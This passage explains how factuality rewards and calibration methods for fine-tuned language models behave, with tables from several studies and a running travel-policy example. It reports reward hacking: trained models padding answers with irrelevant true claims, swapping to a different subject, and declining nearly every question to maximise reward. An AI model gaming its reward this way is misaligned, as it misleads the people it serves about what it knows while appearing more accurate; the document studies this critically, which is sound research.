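VeriScore counts the supported claims (S) and all claims (T) in an answer. The relevance term w is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance contribute to the reward. This λ is unrelated to the one in F-DPO. An answer that breaks the required format gets a reward of −1 instead.

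Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero and also holds down very short answers, since a single true claim earns only 0.5. It doesn't hold them down for long, though. Suppose someone asks the company's model to explain the travel rules, with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, and the judge prefers only the full answer to the reference:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision term | Detail term | Relevance term | Reward |
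|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 24 of 30 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.906 |
| Four safe claims | 4 of 4 | 0.800 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.816 |
| Full answer plus 30 true remarks about travel | 54 of 60 | 0.885 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.925 |
| Accurate article on another subject | 60 of 60 | 0.984 | 0.041 | 0 | 1.025 |

The full answer ranks last when scored on precision alone. The detail term discourages short answers, but it also rewards padding. The relevance term raises the full answer above the four safe claims, but not above the padded answer or the unrelated article.

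Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw padded answers in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model said that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### What happened when they changed the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights on each term to measure its effect. The figures below are averages over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

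| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
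| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision gave the answers that GPT-4o judged worst. It also made more supported claims than the precision-only model, so counting those claims wouldn't have revealed the problem. The researchers read its answers and found that general statements with little relevance to the question had inflated both its precision and its number of supported claims.

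Rewarding both precision and relevance raised precision by less, but still by 23.1 points over the starting model, and GPT-4o preferred the result slightly more often than not. The relevance term could have this effect even though it adds at most 0.1 and padding outweighed it in the invented example. Without the detail term, the full answer would need about 25 true but irrelevant claims to make up for losing the judge's approval, so adding only two or three would lower its score.

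Only part of the 23.1-point gain came from RL. An SFT stage on the most precise of the model's own answers had already raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%. DPO after that stage, using pairs of similar length to discourage brevity, raised it to 67.8%, almost as high as RL did. A developer comparing precision alone would therefore have little reason to choose RL, but GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

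The evaluation used different models to extract and check claims than the training reward did, and a stronger judge of relevance. This makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned the quirks of one checker. But the reward and the evaluation both used VeriScore's procedure, so a weakness in it would affect both. Nobody checked the answers by hand.

### An all-or-nothing reward

An answer with six errors can still earn a high reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) removed partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward) is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any.

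They expected this to be harder to exploit because small changes in style or content can't earn a slightly higher score. In the travel example, the full answer scores 0 because it contains errors, and it would still score 0 with 30 true remarks added. An answer without errors already has the maximum score, so padding can't raise it and could introduce an error that lowers it to 0.

Brevity is a different matter, because a short answer has fewer chances to contain an error. The objective with the drift penalty has a known ideal solution:

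$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The probability of every error-free answer is multiplied by the same factor, so with a small β the ideal model writes only error-free answers, in the same proportions as the starting model did. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to make 5 or 30 claims, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of being correct. About 59% of the short answers are error-free, but only 4% of the long ones are, so the ideal model writes about 14 short answers for every long one. Actual training stops well before this limit, but it also favors short answers. In one comparison by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a model trained with β = 0.001 learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

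In the main experiment, Binary RAR lowered the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%. The model did this mostly by leaving out claims it would have got wrong. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

On short questions, "I don't know" earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing. For every 1,000 PopQA questions, the published rates work out to about 204 right answers, 712 wrong and 84 declined before training, and 180 right, 268 wrong and 552 declined afterwards. The trained model gave 24 fewer right answers and 444 fewer wrong ones. When the researchers told it to guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't added or removed much knowledge. Most employees would probably prefer the trained model, but it wouldn't have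 more information about the travel rules.

Quality also changed little, with the AlpacaEval score falling from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas training with a continuous reward based on VeriScore lowered it to 42.2. That baseline seems to have scored only claims against evidence, so it's closer to the precision-only reward in the table above than to the one with a relevance term. The researchers also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, which would have helped protect these scores.

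A yes-or-no reward doesn't by itself keep answer quality from falling. When Chen, Asai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, quality still fell. It also fell when they kept their own verifier but had it rate answers from 0 to 10, because the model learned the style that the verifier rated highly. The only reward that avoided both declines came from judging the whole answer and giving no credit if it contained any error.

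The verifier looks for contradictions, so an invented detail that the documents don't mention can pass.

### Results from other research groups

Another group has since retrained both rewards, with much smaller gains. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used them as baselines for a method of their own and measured F1. These are averages over five sets of prompts:

| Model | Before RL | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
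|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The Llama model gained about 6.5 points, but the two smaller Qwen models hardly changed. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's F1 went from 39.9 to 40.1 with Binary RAR. The choice of measure doesn't explain why this differs so much from the original result, because F1@20 rises from about 0.35 to 0.51 if a biography goes from 8.8 supported claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6. The difference may come from the training questions, which weren't the same, or from tuning, since researchers have less reason to tune a baseline carefully than their own method.

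In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues, who had no competing method to promote, published a test of five methods. They first tried to reproduce each one in its original setting. The five were FLAME, FactGRPO (their name for the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*), FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. FactAlign uses KTO, with labels for whole answers and for single sentences. KnowRL and FAITH use RL on short questions, and both are meant to encourage a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

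| Method | Published result | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score 5.6 points above the standard pipeline; preferred 51.2% of the time | 2.6 points above; preferred 37.7% of the time |
| FactAlign | F1@100 up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points when retrained; released model up 2.7 |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA score up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Released model up from 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision up from 25.9% to 47.1% | Up from 35.8% to 36.9% |
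| FAITH, without its final correction stage | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

None of the five reproduced in full, but some of the failures are weak evidence against the method. The FactAlign retraining left out a set of general preference data, and the FactAlign paper also reported a small drop without it. The FactGRPO run had about a tenth of the published training steps and used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Its average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first fifth of training to 0.718 in the last, which is too little to show what happens when the reward rises.

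KnowRL's result is more revealing because the published gain did reappear. Its SimpleQA score counts only the questions that the model attempts. On 500 questions, the share declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two. The score still nearly tripled, from 2.0% (nine of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (two of 35). Wrong answers also fell, from about 440 to 33, which is a benefit if a wrong answer does more harm than none. But someone who saw only the score could think that the model had learned more facts.

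### The common benchmark

The scores from Amatya and colleagues in the previous section come from the second part of this test, in which they applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The main results were:

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography | Precision on general factual instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% |
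| FLAME | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% |

No method improved substantially on the starting model. FAITH had the highest biography precision, but its biographies contained fewer than one supported claim on average. FactGRPO improved biography F1 slightly after the researchers removed irrelevant claims, but that gain depended on the choice of K, as described earlier.

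On SimpleQA, the FactGRPO model got 52 of 1,000 questions right, compared with 34 for the starting model. It also got 534 wrong, compared with 154, because it declined to answer half as often. Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so it rose despite the additional errors.

The large drops in TruthfulQA accuracy came from SFT, not the reward. Accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH after their SFT stages. FAITH's SFT data consisted of short answers, and training on them cut the average biography from 274 words to three before RL began. For the four methods with a separate SFT stage, the next stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points. A company that compares only the first and last models can't tell which stage caused a change.

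The test shows that the published gains may not carry over to another model trained on a modest budget, but it doesn't show that factual rewards can't work. It used one 8-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, smaller training budgets than the original papers, and one run per method. FLAME depends on training a model on its own answers, but here many of its SFT answers came from the larger Llama-2-70B. The five methods tested did not include Binary RAR.

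### What the rewards pay for

The clearest case of a reward that pays for the wrong thing is KnowRL's. It gives 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

This exceeds 1 only if p is above two-thirds. A model that knows few of the answers therefore gets the most reward by declining nearly every question. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs, the model ended up declining 97–100% of the questions. Only the run that combined a preparatory SFT stage with the lower learning rate given in the paper avoided this. The expected reward was the same in every run, so whether the model learned to decline nearly everything depended on settings unrelated to facts.

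The FactGRPO reward counts any supported claim, even if it is irrelevant. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, one trained model wrote that it had no information and described the Shaolin Temple instead, which earned 0.84 on the precision term. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it shifted to describing the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

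Their own counts don't show that training made padding more common, though. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.4 for the starting model and 1.1 for the FactGRPO model. On general instructions, the reductions were 4.0 and 4.4. The starting model already padded its answers, and the reward barely rose in this short run. The original ablation is better evidence that optimisation increases padding, because precision and detail both rose while GPT-4o's preference for the answers fell.

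Amatya and colleagues also scored each model's answers with every method's reward. On FLAME's reward, the starting model's answers scored higher than those of the model trained with FLAME. On FactGRPO's reward, the model trained with FactGRPO scored far higher than any other, but only because the others didn't use the required format and got −1. Even a large difference in reward may therefore not reflect a difference in factual accuracy.

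### Testing the gain outside the reward

If the reward rises during training, the model has learned to write answers that this scorer marks more highly. To find out whether the model has become more accurate, the company needs to use a different scorer and new questions, and count what changed in the answers.

The second scorer should use different documents as well as a different language model, since two scorers that search the same document folder will both accept "60 days". Someone with the current handbook could instead mark perhaps 100 answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and note whether each one addresses the question. FactTune's human check is a useful precedent because it showed how much of the gain remained when people did the marking.

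The company should test the model on questions it used neither for training nor for choosing when to stop. For short answers, it should report how many were right, wrong and declined. For longer ones, it should report the numbers of supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims. Suppose the reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.85 and precision from 70% to 90%. If the average answer went from 14 supported claims out of 20 to 18 out of 20, the model is giving employees more correct information. If it went from 14 out of 20 to 4.5 out of 5, employees see fewer errors but have to look up most of the rules themselves.

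## Whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if the model shows low confidence in it. Suppose one version of the company's model answers 90 of 100 travel questions correctly and shows the same high confidence every time. Another version answers 85 correctly but shows low confidence on 20 answers, including 13 of its 15 wrong ones. If employees phone the travel office about those 20, they make seven unnecessary calls but are left with only two wrong answers, compared with ten from the more accurate version.

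This works only if low confidence really does go with wrong answers, and fine-tuning can change that in either direction.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

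$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are their accuracy and average confidence. The Brier score compares each answer's confidence c_i with its result z_i, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(c_i-z_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC, which earlier sections used for warning signals, here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

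Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with a confidence of 0.9 (four of them right) and five with a confidence of 0.6 (two right). The ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. The squared errors add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 in the first group and 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 in the second, or 2.25 in total, so the Brier score is 0.225. The table adds two other models that also get six of the ten right:

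| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on the six right, 0.8 on the four wrong | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1.00 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the company decide which answers to check. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness of ECE in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The third model has the worst ECE, yet the company could catch every error by checking answers with a confidence below 0.85.

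ECE can also improve without any change in confidence. If a model assigns 0.98 confidence to every answer and its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, its ECE falls from 0.38 to 0.23.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Developers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from agreement between repeated answers (as with semantic entropy), or from a percentage that the model writes after its answer. In a variant of the first method, developers ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

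Fine-tuning can move these figures differently. A reward for right answers directly changes the probabilities of the tokens in those answers, but it gives the model no reason to write a more accurate percentage. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, the group-based kind of RL described earlier. These are averages over five benchmarks:

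| Source of confidence | ECE, before | After | AUROC, before | After | Overconfidence, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Stated percentage | 0.435 | 0.372 | 0.609 | 0.532 | 0.426 | 0.363 |

The overconfidence measure, which uses only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose for token probabilities but fell for stated percentages. Some of its values are larger than the ECE, which is impossible under the published formula, so the researchers probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. ECE improved for both kinds of confidence because accuracy rose by about 11 points. AUROC got worse for both, so confidence became less useful for identifying errors.

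When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final token mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, not how likely that option is to be right. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The model switched to that option in 92–100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 1.

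### What the training objective rewards

SFT minimises log loss, which is a proper scoring rule: it is best on average when the stated probability equals the true one. Suppose 60% of the reference answers to the travel question give "30" and 40% give "60", and nothing in the prompt separates the two cases. If the model gives "30" a probability of q, its average loss is

$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$$

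The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1−q), which is zero at q = 0.6. The best model by this measure therefore assigns a probability of 0.6, which is the level of confidence the data justify.

Now suppose an RL reward pays 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is

$$0.6\,q+0.4\,(1-q)=0.4+0.2\,q$$

This keeps rising until q is 1. A model that always answers "30" earns 0.6 on average, and one that answers it 60% of the time earns 0.52, so training favours the first model, whose probabilities no longer show any doubt. The penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this effect. If the starting model gives "30" a probability of 0.6, the ideal solution in the previous section raises it to about 0.92 with β = 0.1 and to practically 1 with β = 0.001.

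DPO has a similar tendency. Its gradient on a pair of answers never quite reaches zero, so long training keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, however weak the evidence for that preference. Preference data can also add bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right.

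The argument for SFT has limits too. SFT calibrates the model to its training data, including outdated documents, and real models never reach the ideal solution. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a weaker condition is enough for calibration. The condition is that no simple adjustment to the finished model's predictions would lower the loss much. An overfitted model can fail this condition on new questions, where reducing its confidence would lower the loss.

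Log loss is computed on tokens, but users care about meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. By this measure, base models' confidence matched their accuracy well, but reasoning before answering and instruction tuning with RL each broke that match.

### SFT, RL and DPO on the same data

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested the theory by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data for 1,600 steps. The data covered seven tasks, from news classification to school mathematics, and also included judging whether an answer is correct. For tasks with fixed labels, confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the others. For open questions, it was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct.

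| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After RL (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly did best on both measures of confidence. RL and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper's summary describes both methods as having degraded confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, as in the example of the model that always reports 0.98. The starting model had already been through RL, so the experiment can't show that RL caused its overconfidence. It does show that SFT can repair an overconfident model and that more RL doesn't.

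On TriviaQA without supporting documents, SFT lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 52.5% but cut ECE from 0.255 to 0.050 and raised AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908. To see whether this was useful, the researchers had each model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. The same change increased the SFT model's lookups from 2% to 84%. When the SFT model looked up documents for 58% of questions, it achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from always looking them up.

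The improvement was mainly in control. When each model looked up documents for about a fifth of the questions, the SFT model gained 8.3 points and the starting model gained a similar 7.9.

Yaldiz and colleagues found a similar contrast in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each on 500 examples of a task, either commonsense questions or deciding whether a prompt is safe, and tested it on that task and a related dataset. Averaging their twelve results for each method gives:

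| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| After SFT | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| After RL (GRPO) | 86.0% | 0.133 |

SFT also improved calibration on the related datasets, which the models hadn't trained on. But the SFT models answered directly, while the RL models reasoned first. After reasoning, the final token has a probability near 1 almost regardless of the question, so some of the difference in calibration between the SFT and RL models must come from where the researchers measured confidence rather than from the training objective.

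### When SFT damages confidence scores

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) was much less favourable to SFT. The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small BART to Qwen2.5-14B, on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. They computed twelve confidence scores for each, which gave 216 combinations of score, dataset and model. SFT made the score worse in 112 combinations (43 statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant).

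They used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) to measure how well each score ranks answers by quality. To compute it, they discarded answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracked the quality of those that remained. A PRR of 1 means the score ranks answers as well as their true quality would, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The nearly even split is less informative than it looks. Some of the twelve scores rise with the model's confidence, while others, such as entropy, fall. The researchers didn't reverse the second kind, so the same change often appears as an improvement in one score and a decline in its opposite. For BART on translation, for example, PRR rose by 0.209 for average token probability and fell by 0.208 for average token entropy.

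The PRR of average token probability rose in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, including all six for reading comprehension. Four of the five declines were in mathematics, and these were large, at 0.26 to 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. SFT can therefore make a model's confidence a much worse guide to its accuracy, but this seems to depend on the task.

During training, PRR also fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, and the confidence score that was best at the start wasn't always best at the end. A company that chooses a confidence score and threshold using one checkpoint can't assume they will work for the next.

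One cause is that token probabilities also reflect how familiar an answer's wording is. On reading comprehension and mathematics, the researchers found a small but statistically significant tendency for confidence to be higher on examples that resembled the training data. In an example from the paper, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After SFT, it gave the opposite answer with a score of 0.70.

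### Why the two findings can both hold

Xie and colleagues used labelled examples to train their model to judge whether answers were right, then used that judgement as its confidence on open questions. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, SFT taught the models only to produce the reference answers. Log loss can calibrate the probabilities it trains, but a score computed later from the wording of a whole translation may still be poorly calibrated.

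Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. When the answer is a single label, as in Yaldiz and colleagues' SFT models, the probability the model assigns to it is a direct estimate of the chance that it is right. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, most tokens are routine wording, and a model can assign higher probability to the wording without getting better at the mathematics. Training for more epochs can make this worse, as with the hyperfitted models that put nearly all their probability on one token.

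The model's initial calibration also matters. Xie and colleagues began with an overconfident model, which left plenty of room for improvement. A base model is often well calibrated already, so fine-tuning can do more damage.

### Confident errors from stage to stage

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked this damage across the training stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama-3.1-8B with a published checkpoint for each stage. They asked each checkpoint 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

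| Stage | Confident and right (approx.) | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,450 | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 2,950 | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 4,740 | 621 | 12% |
| After RL | 5,480 | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors rose more than 13-fold, but confident right answers also rose nearly fourfold, so the last column is the fairer measure. A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of answers given with a confidence of 0.95 or more. The base model met this standard, and each later stage moved further from it. Each stage used different data, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data.

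The number of confident errors depends on how long the answers are. In a second series of checkpoints, based on Mistral-7B, it fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. It fell after SFT because the model had started answering in full sentences, and the less predictable filler words lowered its average probability. The number also depends on the prompt format. A different instruction-tuned Mistral model made 1,630 confident errors with its usual chat format and 864 with the plain format that the researchers used for base models. Its base model made 63.

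The errors seem to be real, since two annotators confirmed 493 of a sample of 500. The effect of instruction tuning on accuracy is less clear. For Mistral-7B, one of the paper's tables shows accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6%, while another shows it rising on both sets of questions.

### Restoring calibration during RL

If RL makes models overconfident because the reward ignores confidence, an obvious remedy is to reward calibration as well as correctness. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) warns that rewarding calibration alone can encourage wrong answers given with low confidence. Suppose the reward is −(c − z)², the negative of the Brier score for one answer, where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right does best by stating 0.7, which earns −0.21 on average. It could instead earn the maximum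 of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

A method called RLCR avoids this by also paying for correctness:

$$r=z-(c-z)^2$$

A model with probability p of being right still does best to state confidence c = p, which scores p − p(1−p) = p² on average. A deliberately wrong answer scores 0, so an honest attempt never scores lower on average.

Ma and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary GRPO, this reward lowered ECE on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 0.515 to 0.224, but also lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%. They argue that calibration and accuracy conflict in an overconfident model because its confident answers are right more often than its others, so training it to give fewer confident answers also leaves it with fewer right ones. Their own method rewards the tokens of the reasoning and answer only for being right, and the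 tokens of the stated percentage only for matching the result and the success rate of the whole group of answers. Across five benchmarks, this gave an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%, which is about the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO.

The cost to accuracy may be smaller than the AIME result suggests. That competition has only 30 problems, and over all five benchmarks RLCR scored 56.5%, against 57.4% for a GRPO model that also stated its confidence. Wang and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-8B, found no cost on average. They tested eight sets of mathematics problems, which resembled the training data, and eight sets of general questions, which didn't:

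| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | General: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| RL for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| SFT on confidence, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

In the same tests, Ma and colleagues' method scored 64.7% on mathematics with an ECE of 0.122, so separating the goals improved calibration slightly over RLCR but did not improve accuracy.

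The method in the last row of the table addresses a different obstacle. RL can reinforce only what a model already does, and fewer than 5% of the answers from the starting models that Wang and colleagues examined came with a stated confidence below 0.5. The researchers therefore began with an SFT stage that taught the model to use the whole range of percentages. This required extra computation, since they had to sample 50 answers to each training question to find out how often the model got it right.

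Yaldiz and colleagues instead changed how the model is trained on the final answer token. When an answer is wrong, their method pushes the probabilities of the options closer together. This lowered the average ECE from 0.133 with ordinary GRPO to 0.085, while average accuracy stayed at about 86%. But for the 4-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions, accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 81.8% for GRPO.

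Xie and colleagues recommend a short SFT stage after RL, but this stage can lower accuracy. When they trained on the original solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

For DPO, Huang and colleagues capped the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. On Mistral-7B, the cap reduced confident errors from 2,409 to 1,559 after eight epochs, but made almost no difference after one epoch (1,630 against 1,591).

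None of this guarantees good calibration on unfamiliar questions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ECE was about twice as high on general questions as on mathematics, even with the best training. The travel-claim company should therefore measure calibration on its employees' questions.

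## How much results change when the fine-tuning is repeated

If the company fine-tuned its starting model again on the same documents with the same settings, the new model would almost certainly answer some questions differently. Its answer to a question might be "30 days" where the first model's was "60 days". A test of a single fine-tuned model therefore measures only one of the models that the same procedure could have produced.

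### What a random seed changes

A random seed is the number from which software generates the random choices in a training run. In fine-tuning, it affects the order of the training batches and the initial values of the weights, as Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) explain in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. With LoRA, only the added weights can start from random values, because the rest come from the starting model. In RL, the seed can also change the answers the model writes during training.

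These small differences can grow because each update starts from the weights left by the last one. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated an experiment on image classifiers in which changing a single bit of the initial weights made runs differ as much as changing the whole seed. The result depended on how long training lasted.

Reusing a seed makes a run easier to repeat, but it doesn't show how the results would differ with another seed. Researchers also have to check what their seed controls. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results for three seeds, but the seed didn't control how the data was shuffled. All three runs used the examples in the same order, so the reported variation is probably too small.

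### Three sources of uncertainty

Suppose the fine-tuned model scores two points higher than its starting model. The company could have measured a different gain with other questions, with other sampled answers to the same questions, or with another training run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the first two sources. Adding a term for the training run gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured gain:

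$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ans}}^2}{K}\right)}$$

Here R is the number of fine-tuned models, n is the number of questions, and K is the number of answers each model gives to each question. σ_run is the standard deviation of accuracy between training runs that would remain with unlimited questions. ω² measures how much the gain varies between questions, and σ_ans² measures how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question again. With several runs, the formula slightly overstates the error, because averaging over models also reduces part of the second term.

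Sampling more answers per question reduces only the σ_ans² part, and using more questions reduces everything inside the brackets. Only more training runs reduce the first term. A developer who tests one model on a million questions will know its accuracy almost exactly, but still won't know how accurate a model from the next training run would be.

Results from a single model can't be used to estimate how much scores vary between fine-tuning runs (σ_run), because the same weights answer every question and a different seed can shift many answers together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. The pairs had significantly different scores more often than chance would predict on one test of factual questions, but less often on a commonsense test.

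### Spread and agreement across seeds

Researchers can describe the effect of the seed by the spread of the scores, usually their standard deviation, or by how often two runs give the same answer. For two fine-tuned models A and B, N questions and correct answers r_i, the two measures of agreement are

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i^A=y_i^B]\qquad\text{agreement on correct answers}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i^A=y_i^B=r_i]$$

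where **1** is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model that classifies text, five times on each of 13 tasks. For each task, they averaged the agreement over all ten pairs of runs. The table shows five of the tasks, each with two possible answers. The last column, which the study doesn't report, is calculated from its agreement figures and test sizes.

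| Task | Accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Same answer | Both right | Standard deviation if answers changed independently (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 92.0% | 0.07 | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0.07 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 96.8% | 93.0% | 0.17 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 94.8% | 82.4% | 0.28 |
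| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 79.1% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is likelier?) | 73.2% | 12.83 | 67.6% | 57.0% | 4.02 |

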